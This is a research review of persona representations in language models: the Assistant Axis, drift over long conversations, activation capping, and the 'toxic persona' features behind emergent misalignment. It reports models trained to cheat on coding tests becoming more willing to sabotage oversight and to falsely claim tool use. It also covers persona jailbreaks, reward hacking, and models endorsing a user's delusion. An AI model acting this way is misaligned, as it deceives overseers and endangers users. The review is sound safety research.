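*Many Are My Names* compared Gemma-3-4B in three settings: answering as the Assistant, playing a persona and writing a story. The personas were a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. The researchers selected sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that distinguished these settings and steered with each one. A language model described the effects, and the researchers checked its descriptions by hand. They repeated the work on Llama-3.1-8B with SAEs from another team.

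In both models, personas the model role-played kept many of the Assistant's features, while story characters kept very few. At the middle layer studied, the Assistant shared 44 of the selected features with role-play and 7 with stories in Gemma, compared with 27 for role-play and 2 for stories in Llama. One Gemma feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the Assistant and for every persona, including the dog. In Llama, features for the Assistant's habits and AI identity were active in an average of 74% of Assistant samples and 56% of role-play samples, but at most 0.1% of stories.

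The Assistant Axis is computed by subtracting the average role from the Assistant, so if a model playing a pirate keeps part of the Assistant, the subtraction cancels whatever they have in common. The axis would then measure how immersed the model is in another character more than everything that makes it an assistant.

Both models also had features for such immersion, which the researchers call Immersive Simulation Mode. Suppressing these features made a character sound like an assistant describing the part. The features behaved differently in the two models when a user was emotional. Over ten-turn conversations, Gemma's main immersion feature was strongly active from the first reply, while Llama's started at zero and reached its usual role-play level by the fourth turn. There were only 12 emotional conversations, and Gemma's quick start is partly a result of selection, since the researchers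 chose the opening prompts partly because they had activated the feature in Gemma.

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, looked at attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They extracted a persona vector vᵢ from the output of each head. A layer's attention output is the sum of its H heads' outputs, so they scored each head by how far its vector points along the sum:

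sᵢ = vᵢ · (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_H)

In Qwen2.5-7B, the same three heads in layer 20 scored highest for all six traits tested, which ranged from evil to humorous. In Llama-3.1-8B, three heads in layer 14 did. Switching off high-scoring heads in Qwen, starting with these three, sharply reduced the traits, while switching off random heads did not. In both models, steering only the three heads usually gave a better balance of trait strength and coherence than steering the residual stream. (For hallucination, Qwen needed three heads in layer 19.)

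The two families therefore share a compact mechanism, but a setting from one would fail in the other. Layer 20 is about 71% of the way through Qwen, and layer 14 is about 44% of the way through Llama. Llama also had exceptions when increasing evil, sycophancy and hallucination, where steering the residual stream just after attention worked better than steering the heads.

The pattern was less clear in two larger models. In Gemma-3-12B, steering worked at about six attention layers, and persona vectors changed direction sharply at several points instead of one. In the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the effective layers were also spread out, and the best layer depended on the trait.

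### Why Gemma might differ

Gemma is the exception in several of these studies, but they used different Gemma models and measured different things, so they may not all have found the same difference.

The order of the components could be part of the explanation for the Assistant Axis study. If two directions have nearly equal variance, small differences between models can swap or blend them. Blending that rotates a component by 52 degrees reduces its correlation with the original to 0.61, even if both models contain the same two directions. A mixture of Gemma's later components may therefore separate hives from teenagers. Researchers could check this by testing whether Gemma's first ten components together predict Qwen's PC2 scores.

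Another possibility is that Gemma plays the roles differently. Lu and colleagues had each model write its own answers, so differences in the text would produce differences in the vectors. Running Qwen and Llama on Gemma's answers would test this. Differences in role-playing can't explain the anchor results, though, because all five models in the anchor study read the same prompts.

Those results suggest a measurement problem. The ten-way classifier recognized only 1% of Gemma's math prompts, yet the classifier that separated math from other questions had an AUROC of 0.97. The first task depends on where Gemma's activations lie in the shared coordinates, while the second depends only on their order along one direction. So Gemma separates math from other subjects much as the other models do, but its activations lie in the wrong region. Kim and Han also trained classifiers on Gemma alone and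 tested them on Mistral, where the average AUROC was 0.92, almost as good as with any other single source.

A few entries with unusually large variation could cause this, since they would dominate every cosine similarity. Sadeghi and Becker found far larger activations in a Gemma model than in a Llama model. Subtracting the anchors' average removes what the activations share, but does not stop highly variable entries from dominating. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation before computing the similarities would show whether Gemma then resembles the other families.

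Architecture may be the underlying reason. Izawa and colleagues suggest that Gemma 3's normalization or attention design could change where personas form. The model rescales activations before and after each component, and mixes attention over nearby text with attention over the whole context. Gemma 2 has both features too. But these features can't be the only cause of spread-out persona layers, because Qwen3-30B-A3B lacks them and showed much the same spread. Izawa and colleagues also suggest that larger models have room to spread persona formation across more layers.

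Google trained Gemma 2 9B to imitate a larger model, but this is a weaker explanation for Gemma's difference from the other families, because the 27B version, which Google trained from scratch, also differs from them. Post-training is also unlikely to be the main cause of the role result, since Gemma's base model has nearly the same components when it processes the same answers.

Measurement seems to explain much of the anchor result, but the role result is still unresolved. *Many Are My Names*, which looks most closely at individual features, found broadly the same organization in Gemma and Llama. That makes it less likely that Gemma represents personas in a fundamentally different way. Even so, a monitoring method can fail because of how activations are scaled, and nobody outside a frontier lab can tell whether its models would cause the same problem.

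### Which kinds of similarity hold between families

The most widely supported claim is that the same method for finding persona directions works across model families. Besides the work on the models above, *PERSONA* applied Chen and colleagues' method to both ends of the Big Five personality traits, such as outgoing and solitary. In tests with Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, adjusting these vectors during a conversation won up to 91% of comparisons on how well the model stayed in character. Some traits were hard to bring out. Steering raised the score for "self-interested" only from 7.7 to 20.8 out of 100, probably because the trait conflicts with safety training.

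| Sense of "generalizes" | What holds between families | Where it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Method transfer | Contrast vectors change behavior in Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral | Traits that conflict with safety training |
| Structural similarity | PC1 for roles in three families; behavior and topic directions in four | Later role components; Gemma in anchor coordinates |
| Causal similarity | Steering toward the Assistant reduces harmful answers in three families | The characters that appear when steering away |
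| Direct transfer | None shown without a fitted map or anchors | Effective layers and heads differ |

Anchor projection comes closest to direct transfer because it needs no labeled examples for the new model, though it still requires access to that model's activations. A frontier developer could provide these for 300 prompts with little compute and find out whether its model groups with the four similar families or differs from them, as Gemma does. To learn about personas, researchers would first need to replace the ten test directions with role vectors from several open models.

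## Whether persona drift and its remedy hold beyond the models first tested

A developer could use the Assistant Axis to notice when a model slips out of character during an ordinary conversation, and perhaps to stop it. Lu and colleagues tried both in open models. Other researchers have since looked for similar slips in closed models, where they can read only the text. Both groups call what they found "persona drift", but a change in activations can occur without a change in behavior, and vice versa.

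### Fifteen turns with a simulated user

Lu and colleagues described 20 users, five for each of four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, talk resembling therapy, and philosophical discussion of AI. Kimi K2 suggested 20 topics for each user, and they ran 100 conversations of each kind. A language model played the user for up to 15 turns while Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B or Llama 3.3 70B replied without a system prompt. They repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user so that the results would not depend on one model's habits. At each turn, they averaged the activations over the reply and across conversations, then projected the result onto the axis.

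The models mostly stayed within the Assistant's usual range during coding and writing, but moved far away from it in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This broad pattern held for all three models with all three simulated users, so it does not depend on one model family. Llama moved furthest in philosophical conversations, and Gemma also moved away in some writing tasks, probably because the users asked for particular creative voices.

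These conversations may overstate how often drift happens in practice. The simulated user was told that its purpose was "evoking interesting persona behavior", and one of the philosophical users was a media artist who treats chats as joint world-building. People checked the transcripts for naturalness, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users are probably not fully realistic.

### Whether "drift" is the right word

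A model's position on the Assistant axis can largely be predicted from the user message it is answering, although "drift" suggests a gradual movement away from the Assistant. Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into vectors with a small text-embedding model and used each one to predict where the next reply would fall on the axis. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply.

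Requests for checklists, technical explanations, and edits kept the model near the Assistant persona. It drifted away when users disclosed distress, asked for a distinctive literary voice, or pressed it to describe its inner experience.

The 10% figure may look like evidence that something other than the message drives the change, but a model with no memory of its earlier position could produce it too. Suppose the latest message explains a share s of the variation in position and the rest is independent noise. If the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation of ρ, the latest message explains this share of the change:

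R² = s(1 − ρ)² / [2(1 − sρ)]

With s = 0.65 and ρ = 0.5, which is plausible for a conversation that stays on one topic, the result is 0.12. The data are therefore consistent with a model that responds only to the user's latest message. They do not rule out some effect of earlier messages, which researchers could test by sending the same message after different conversations.

One of Lu and colleagues' case studies suggests that conversation can also bring the model back to the Assistant persona. They told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and its projection dropped. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought the projection back to the Assistant range. Qwen had consistently answered earlier unethical requests, but it then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

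A conversation can escalate even if the model has no momentum of its own, because the user and the model respond to each other. *AI Psychosis* (2026) measured language related to delusions in simulated conversations with several model families, including GPT-5. The score rose with an average slope of 0.021 in the treatment group and fell with a slope of 0.018 in the control group. This shows that similar escalation occurs with a closed model, but not whether the model's activations move along anything like the Assistant Axis.

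Over long conversations, models can also move toward their default character. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) prompted three models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, to be sarcastic or cold and followed them for 100 turns. Each model's style moved back toward its own default. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the idea that, without a human partner, a model's character settles into whatever training reinforced most. If so, the length of a conversation may not by itself pull a model away from the Assistant, and the content matters more.

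### Position on the axis and harmful answers

Leaving the Assistant range matters mainly if it makes harm more likely. To test whether it does, Lu and colleagues combined 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions, which gave 2,750 opening exchanges at many positions on the axis. They followed each opening with each of 440 harmful questions, which made 1.21 million combinations per model.

The position of the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful second replies at 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model, and so accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further away, the rate depended heavily on the role, since a model that drifts from the Assistant can take on a kind character as well as a cruel one. A monitoring system could therefore treat a position near the Assistant end as a sign of low risk,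 but it would need other evidence before treating a distant position as dangerous.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about ordinary conversations. A role prompt such as "demon" lowered the projection and was still in the conversation when the harmful question arrived, so the prompt, rather than the low projection, could have caused the harmful answer. A therapy-like conversation with the same projection might carry a very different risk.

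### How activation capping works

Despite its name, activation capping as Lu and colleagues used it sets a floor on the projection:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is the floor. If the projection is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Otherwise the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change.

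In the three-number model from earlier, the unit axis is about (0.83, 0, −0.55). With a floor of 2.5, capping has these effects:

| Activation | Projection before | Activation after capping | Projection after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default Assistant mean (4, 1, 0) | 3.33 | (4, 1, 0) | 3.33 |
| New activation (2, 1, 1) | 1.11 | (3.16, 1, 0.23) | 2.50 |
| Role mean (1, 1, 2) | −0.28 | (3.31, 1, 0.46) | 2.50 |

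Ordinary steering would add the same amount to all three activations, including the Assistant's, which didn't need correcting. Capping never changes the second entry, so it would not correct a harmful change confined to that entry.

Lu and colleagues tried setting the floor at several percentiles of the projections from 912,000 earlier answers, and the 25th gave the best balance between safety and capability. They note that this is close to the default Assistant's average projection. Since most of the 912,000 answers were not default Assistant answers, the percentile presumably counts from the Assistant end. A floor at the average is strict, because capping would alter about half of normal answers if they are spread evenly around their average.

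### What capping achieved in Qwen and Llama

Capping a single layer wasn't enough, so Lu and colleagues searched for the best range of layers in each model.

| Setting | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Carried over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis | Computed at each layer | Computed at each layer | No, refitted |
| Layers capped | 46 to 53 of 64 | 56 to 71 of 80 | No, though both ranges start about 70% of the way through |
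| Percentile for the floor | 25th | 25th | Yes |
| Numerical value of the floor | From Qwen's answers | From Llama's answers | No, refitted |

The paper reports no capping test for Gemma, so the main test of the remedy omits the model whose later role components differed most from those of the others. Capping might well work on Gemma too, since steering it toward the Assistant succeeded.

On 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks, capping with the best settings reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in both models. This reduction is relative to how often the unsteered models complied, so the capped models would still give harmful answers in between 26% and 35% of cases.

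The researchers also measured instruction following (541 problems), general knowledge (1,400), grade-school math (1,000) and emotional intelligence (171). Capping did not lower performance overall, and some settings slightly improved it. But they chose the layers and floor using these same benchmarks and the same kind of jailbreaks, so the results could somewhat overstate how well capping works. The benchmarks didn't include fiction writing or long coding tasks, where a strict floor might cause problems.

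In a related experiment, the team capped along PC1 instead of the Assistant Axis and ran the models with vLLM, which is faster than the Transformers library but consistently gave benchmark scores 2% to 3% worse. Capping along PC1 was less effective at preventing harmful answers in both models, and Qwen worked best with a different floor and earlier layers. So two directions that look similar within one model may need different settings.

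The evidence on drift in longer conversations consists of case studies. In one, Qwen told a user who believed they had awakened an AI that they were not losing touch with reality, even after the user mentioned worried relatives. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, the models responded more cautiously, and Llama identified the signs of serious distress. These replays are good evidence that capping can change dangerous answers, but there were only a few, and real users would have responded differently to the new replies.

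### Later uses of capping

No one appears to have published a replication of capping on the Assistant Axis in another model. The closest later tests use capping for other purposes.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies capping to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The researchers capped other directions at layer 35 while the model was reasoning, using a ceiling to suppress unwanted content and a floor to bring in references to the model's written guidelines. They had to choose new thresholds, and a stronger effect came with more interference in the rest of the reasoning. The results suggest capping can be used on a model's reasoning, which Lu and colleagues didn't try, but the researchers did not test whether it can stabilize the Assistant persona there.

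*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses a floor to keep a model describing a concept in coherent English instead of acting it out. It calibrates a separate floor for each layer, halfway between the tails of the two kinds of output, and uses cosine similarity instead of the raw projection. Cosine similarity may make sense when applying capping to a new model family, because it does not depend on the size of the activations.

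Yoo and colleagues ran the closest related test on the Assistant Axis, although they used steering instead of capping and again used only Qwen3-32B. Steering toward the Assistant with each language's own axis reduced harmful help slightly more than steering with the English axis at every strength, but the difference was statistically significant at only one strength, where it was 1.8 percentage points. Using the English axis in other languages therefore caused fewer problems than using the English floor described earlier.

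### ContextEcho and behavior in closed models

Researchers without access to a model's activations can still test whether its behavior changes after a long session. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did this for 23 models from 10 organizations in *CONTEXTECHO*. They took snapshots at 12 points in a real coding session of 1,242 user turns and 9,643 agent steps, such as editing a file or running a command. At each point they copied the context, asked the model an unrelated question, and discarded the copy so no question could affect a later one.

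Their main measure used five questions, including "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3, giving high scores to answers that denied having preferences and low scores to those that simply chose Python. The researchers compared answers given after part of the real session with answers given after meaningless filler text of the same length. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session, so a positive gap means the real session made the answers less like those of a conventional assistant.

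| Model | After filler | After the session | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 2.53 | 1.70 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

The gaps ranged from −0.15 to 0.83 among the 22 models tested at all 12 points. Kimi K2.6 had a gap of 1.00, measured at only one point. Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. Simple factual questions produced almost no gap, so the session had not simply made the models worse at answering questions in general.

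A model's family didn't predict its gap well. Anthropic's models ranged from −0.05 to 0.83 and Nvidia's from 0.25 to 0.83. Whether a model was trained to reason didn't predict the gap much either. Leaving out Kimi, the average gap was 0.47 for the 11 reasoning models and 0.35 for the 11 others, and the two groups overlapped a lot. Newer models tested in September 2026 varied even more, from 0.01 for GPT-6 to 1.20 for Claude Opus 5.

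A gap near zero can mean different things. Llama gave conventional assistant answers with or without the coding session, while Opus 4.1 rarely gave them in either case, so its score had little room to fall. The persona score also did not capture a change in Opus 4.1 that a developer would notice. After the real session, the model was 17.5 percentage points less likely to follow an instruction to output a single command and nothing else, and its replies to such instructions were typically at least seven times as long.

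### How much of the behavioral change is drift

Ding and colleagues extended the work to 57 sessions, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the main model. The gap was already present at the first point measured in each session and then declined slightly. In a closer look at the start of the original session, Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after a single agent step, while Sonnet 4.6 had almost none after five steps but 0.68 after 25. The change can happen almost at once, as in the activation experiments, so "drift" is a misleading name for it.

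The details of the session also mattered little. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had about the same effect as the real history. Compaction, in which a coding agent replaces earlier context with a summary, changed the gap by an average of only −0.03 across 169 events. The models seem to respond to the general kind of text in their context.

The models may partly be imitating Claude. All 23 read a transcript that Claude wrote, and Ding and colleagues did not test most of them on their own sessions. In the larger collection, sessions from Anthropic's Claude Code produced a gap about twice as large as sessions from OpenAI's Codex did. A GPT model that reads thousands of words of Claude's work might pick up Claude's way of speaking, which would be a different problem from losing its own character over time.

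The size of the effect also depends heavily on the judge and the comparison. For Sonnet 5, the main judge found an average gap of 0.17 points, but the averages from five judges ranged from −0.12 to 0.17, and their combined estimate was 0.04. The gap was 0.68 when measured against a fresh chat instead of filler. The judges agreed more on which models changed most, so the rankings are more reliable than the absolute numbers.

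Outsiders can't cap a closed model's activations, so Ding and colleagues tried a short written reminder. In Sonnet 5, it raised the average score from 1.54 to 2.91, compared with 1.90 to 2.16 for similarly structured reminders about unrelated matters. The effect is large, but the reminder states that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which is nearly the answer the judge rewards. On several strict formatting tasks, an unrelated reminder worked about as well.

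### Why coding can look both safe and unsafe

Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps models near the Assistant, while Ding and colleagues found that coding sessions often change how models describe themselves. Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B. Llama's results were consistent across the two studies, as it stayed near the Assistant during coding and showed no behavioral gap afterward. Qwen also stayed near the Assistant in the first study, but in the second it showed a positive gap in all 57 sessions, averaging 0.47.

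The results do not necessarily conflict, because the researchers took their measurements at different moments. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the model was helping with code. Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask a personal question. If the latest message largely determines a model's position, a question about beautiful code could move the model away from the Assistant even though the coding itself did not. The filler comparison shows that earlier context also affects the answer, an effect that the regression on single messages could not isolate.

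ContextEcho and The Assistant Axis also differ on what counts as leaving the Assistant. A model that prefers Python can still be a helpful assistant, and most models in the ContextEcho experiments still identified themselves correctly when asked who they were. Some developers may even want their models to express preferences. The Assistant Axis, by contrast, separates ordinary answers from role-play, so it may not detect a slightly more personal tone.

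Ding and colleagues tried once to connect the two measures, using the published Assistant Axis in Qwen 3 32B. They calculated how far the coding session had shifted the model's projection compared with a fresh chat, then added back 0.5, 1 or 1.5 times that amount at layer 32. The projection recovered, but the persona score fell by 0.24 points. Restoring the projection therefore didn't restore the behavior in this test, though four conditions, including no steering, are too few to show that steering made the answers worse.

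This is the most direct evidence that activation drift and behavioral drift do not always occur together. But it is not a fair test of capping, because Ding and colleagues steered only one layer, while Lu and colleagues capped eight later layers in Qwen and found that several were necessary. Ding and colleagues also did not check whether the steered answers remained fluent.

### Measuring activations and behavior together

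A better experiment would record both measures in the same replies. Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B would be good starting models because their axes and capping settings already exist and their behavior after coding differs. Each model should complete its own coding, therapy-like and philosophical conversations, so that it is not imitating another model's transcript.

Researchers would copy the conversation at several points and send each copy the same coding request, personal question and harmful request. They would also send these messages in a fresh chat and after filler. Because the final messages would be identical, any difference in the replies would have to come from the earlier context. They could then generate the replies again with capping at the layers that worked before, and with a random direction as a control. Several judges should score the replies separately for identity, expressed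 preferences and harm, since a single persona score mixes changes that matter with changes that may not.

| Axis position | Behavior | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Changes, and capping reverses the change | The axis tracks the drift and helps cause it |
| Falls | Changes, but capping does not reverse it | The axis is a warning sign but a poor remedy |
| Falls | Does not change | The axis is responding to topic or style |
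| Steady | Changes | The behavior depends on something the axis misses |

The answer could easily differ between harmful replies and harmless preferences. For instance, capping might prevent Qwen from encouraging a delusion but have no effect on whether it names a favorite programming language. Only the developer of a closed model could fill in the first column, but it could use the same conversations and final messages and would not have to publish the activations.

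## Persona features behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and in open models

Closed and open models can be compared unusually directly on emergent misalignment, because OpenAI looked for its cause inside GPT-4o and outside researchers then ran much the same search in open-weight models.

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the rate of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the flawed code alone could not explain it.

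GPT-4o was a leading model in its time, but newer models have long surpassed it. Studies of its internals therefore provide evidence about a model from a frontier lab, but not about today's frontier models.

### How OpenAI searched GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that training on data other than code can also cause emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and every dataset made the model broadly misaligned. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones.

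To find the cause, they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using text from its pretraining data. The SAE had 2.1 million features, 64 of them active on each token. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after the bad fine-tuning and calculated the change in each feature:

Δᵢ = (mean activation of feature i after) − (mean activation before)

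They averaged these changes over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features that had risen most. A feature can rise without causing misalignment, so they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 and graded its answers. They then tried the 40 most harmful at a range of strengths, allowing at most 10% of answers to become incoherent, and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

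The most powerful of the ten features was the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats, on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to adopt an unrestricted persona. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Each of the other nine also caused misalignment when added and suppressed it when subtracted. Several of them represent sarcasm or satire, but a few, such as one for first-person narrative, are hard to describe as personas.

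The toxic persona feature also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones perfectly. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature had already risen while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. But Wang and colleagues tested the feature on the same family of fine-tuned models they had used to find it, so a developer should not expect perfect detection elsewhere.

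Wang and colleagues suggest that training on bad advice, such as bad car advice, strengthens the toxic persona because the persona makes the bad answers easier to predict. They tested this by steering the original model toward the persona, without any training, and measuring its prediction error on each dataset. The error fell on all the bad-advice datasets and rose on almost all the good-advice ones. Training that reduces the error would therefore tend to strengthen the persona feature, which also produces the persona's other behavior.

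It may seem odd that a change to a model's weights could act like steering, which changes only activations. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Turner and colleagues, provides a very simple case. They produced the effect by training only a rank-1 adapter, which adds a small correction to a single weight matrix W:

Wx → Wx + u(a·x)

Here x is the input to the matrix, and u and a are the two vectors that training adjusts. If the matrix writes to the residual stream and a·x stays about the same from token to token, the adapter adds roughly the same multiple of u at every token, which is what steering does. *Where is the Mind?* makes the same point about adapters in general.

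Bad fine-tuning also weakens some features. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported that many of the features that weakened most in GPT-4o concern answering questions or giving advice. The one that weakened most is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model. But subtracting such features from the original model often did little harm. Losing the Assistant's usual features may leave a model open to other characters without steering it toward a bad one.

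### Reinforcement learning and repair

Another model wrote the bad answers used to fine-tune GPT-4o after being told to be wrong, so GPT-4o might have learned that model's character from thousands of examples. Reinforcement learning is a cleaner test because the model writes its own answers and receives only a score.

Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with graders that rewarded wrong answers about code, health, law and car maintenance. Significant misalignment appeared in many of these areas, and was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. In its written reasoning, the original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT, while the retrained ones sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona or names from well-known jailbreaks, such as AntiGPT. The graders' scores carried little information about character, so the result suggests that the model already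 had a bad persona available. But Wang and colleagues looked for SAE features only in GPT-4o, so the evidence about personas in o3-mini comes from its text.

Training GPT-4o and o3-mini to cheat on coding tests, a more realistic fault, had milder effects. Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but they became more willing to sabotage oversight and to claim they had used tools they didn't have. The toxic persona feature's activation rose in the cheating version of GPT-4o, though less than in the broadly misaligned models.

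Training on only about 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar number of good answers to health questions reduced it to 0.5%. Some other bad behaviors took longer to fade. After the health training, the toxic persona feature's activation fell but stayed above its original level, which a test of behavior alone would not have shown.

### The same search in four open models

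In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the search in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal and security answers, and trained a control model on good answers in the same area. Comparing the two removes changes that any training in that area would cause. Models trained on the harmful answers had misalignment rates of 17% to 35%, while the controls never exceeded 0.5%.

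The features that rose were much the same kinds as in GPT-4o: jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play. Features for refusal, safety and the assistant's identity fell. Vetter and colleagues then chose 126 candidate features, partly by reading their descriptions, and steered the aligned models with each one. Twenty-five of them produced misalignment while keeping at least 90% of answers coherent.

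| Model | Strongest feature | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 25% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% | 35% |

The feature in Gemma 3 27B is the closest match to GPT-4o's toxic persona. It activates on attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode, and steering with it makes the model call itself a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans. The two highest rates in the table are both from Gemma models, and the SAEs came from different teams, so the table is weak evidence that persona features become more powerful in larger models, and it would be unwise to extend the apparent trend to a frontier model.

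Random features from the same lists almost never caused misalignment, so it is unlikely that any strong disturbance would cause it. In Gemma 2, subtracting one feature reduced misalignment to about 1%. In Llama, strengthening an assistant-related feature reduced the rate after medical training from 23% to under 2%, much like OpenAI's result with GPT-4o. But in Qwen and Gemma 2, suppressing the features that caused the most misalignment did not reliably reduce it. A model may be able to misbehave in several ways, and suppressing one helps only if training strengthened that one.

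Vetter and colleagues also ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 of the harmful features. The top documents included fan pages about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion pieces. This is roughly what we would expect if the features come from human writing. But the companies do not publish their training data, so the ranking can't show what created the features.

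Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, even after the researchers tidied them and added matching questions. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, with about a third of answers incoherent. When a language model instead used the documents as inspiration for new questions and answers, the rate reached 10.4% in Gemma 3 27B, with few incoherent answers. The same procedure with random documents gave 4.0%, so the subject matter contributed too. Wang and colleagues similarly found that flawed human-written code and math answers caused almost no misalignment in GPT-4o unless the model also became incoherent, and that they barely activated the toxic persona feature. It is a little surprising that human text brings out the personas so poorly if they come from human text. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the persona already exists and training only has to attach it to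 the assistant, which is more efficient with text in the assistant's own format.

### One direction or several

Other open-model work uses differences in mean activations instead of SAEs. Turner and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters. In 14-billion-parameter models, they reached 40% misalignment with 99% of answers coherent. In a companion paper, *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They computed the vector from the mean activations of aligned answers to those of misaligned answers. Adding this vector made the original model misaligned, and removing it made many differently trained models less misaligned.

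Nadaf tested whether such a direction exists before any bad training, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model read identical answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and one as carefully cautious. Because the words were the same, the difference in activations reflected what the model had been told about the speaker. From these differences Nadaf extracted a small subspace, meaning a set of directions. Nadaf then removed it during bad fine-tuning, with the removal of a random subspace as a control, and separately added it to the original model:

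| Intervention | Misalignment |
|---|---|
| Remove the subspace throughout bad fine-tuning | Falls from 27.7% to 0% |
| Remove a random subspace of the same dimension | 27.5% |
| Add the subspace to the original model | Rises to 45.4% at the largest usable dose |

This is strong causal evidence that the model had the necessary directions before the bad training. However, removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the bad advice it was being trained on. Nadaf may have removed the model's ability to play any reckless adviser, in which case it is less surprising that broad misalignment disappeared. Removing the subspace after training instead eliminated about a third of the misalignment. Either the trained model also expresses misalignment in other ways, or the later intervention was weaker.

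The fine-tuning method also matters. Most open-model studies use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* compared LoRA with training all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code. LoRA produced 3.4% misalignment and moved the model toward the persona direction, while full training produced 0.3% and moved it slightly away. Yet OpenAI trained all of GPT-4o's weights, and insecure code still caused broad misalignment. Either GPT-4o is more susceptible or some other difference in training is responsible. Nobody outside OpenAI can run the comparison needed to find out which.

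The same study found that subtracting the persona direction during full training on bad medical advice raised misalignment from about 24% to about 50%. Preventative steering instead adds the vector during training. Subtracting it makes training compensate for what was removed.

### How closely the results match

The basic mechanism is the same in GPT-4o and the open models. Bad fine-tuning strengthens existing features for unpleasant characters and weakens features for the assistant, and steering with either kind can change the model's behavior. In both cases, the features that strengthened most were not necessarily the ones that most influenced behavior. The method therefore transfers between one closed model and three open model families, and the features' causal effects are fairly similar.

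The sizes of the effects are not comparable, because the searches differed at nearly every stage:

| | GPT-4o | Vetter and colleagues' open models |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the SAE | 2.1 million | 131,000 or 262,000 |
| Features tested by steering | 1,000 | 126, partly chosen by hand |
| Misaligned model compared with | The original model | A model trained on good answers |
| Fine-tuning | All weights | LoRA, with weights compressed to 4 bits |
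| Questions used to score steering | 44, with a stricter grader | 8 |

A difference in rate between Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o would therefore mean very little. The larger SAE could also split one villain feature into several, or have features for rare characters that a smaller one would lack.

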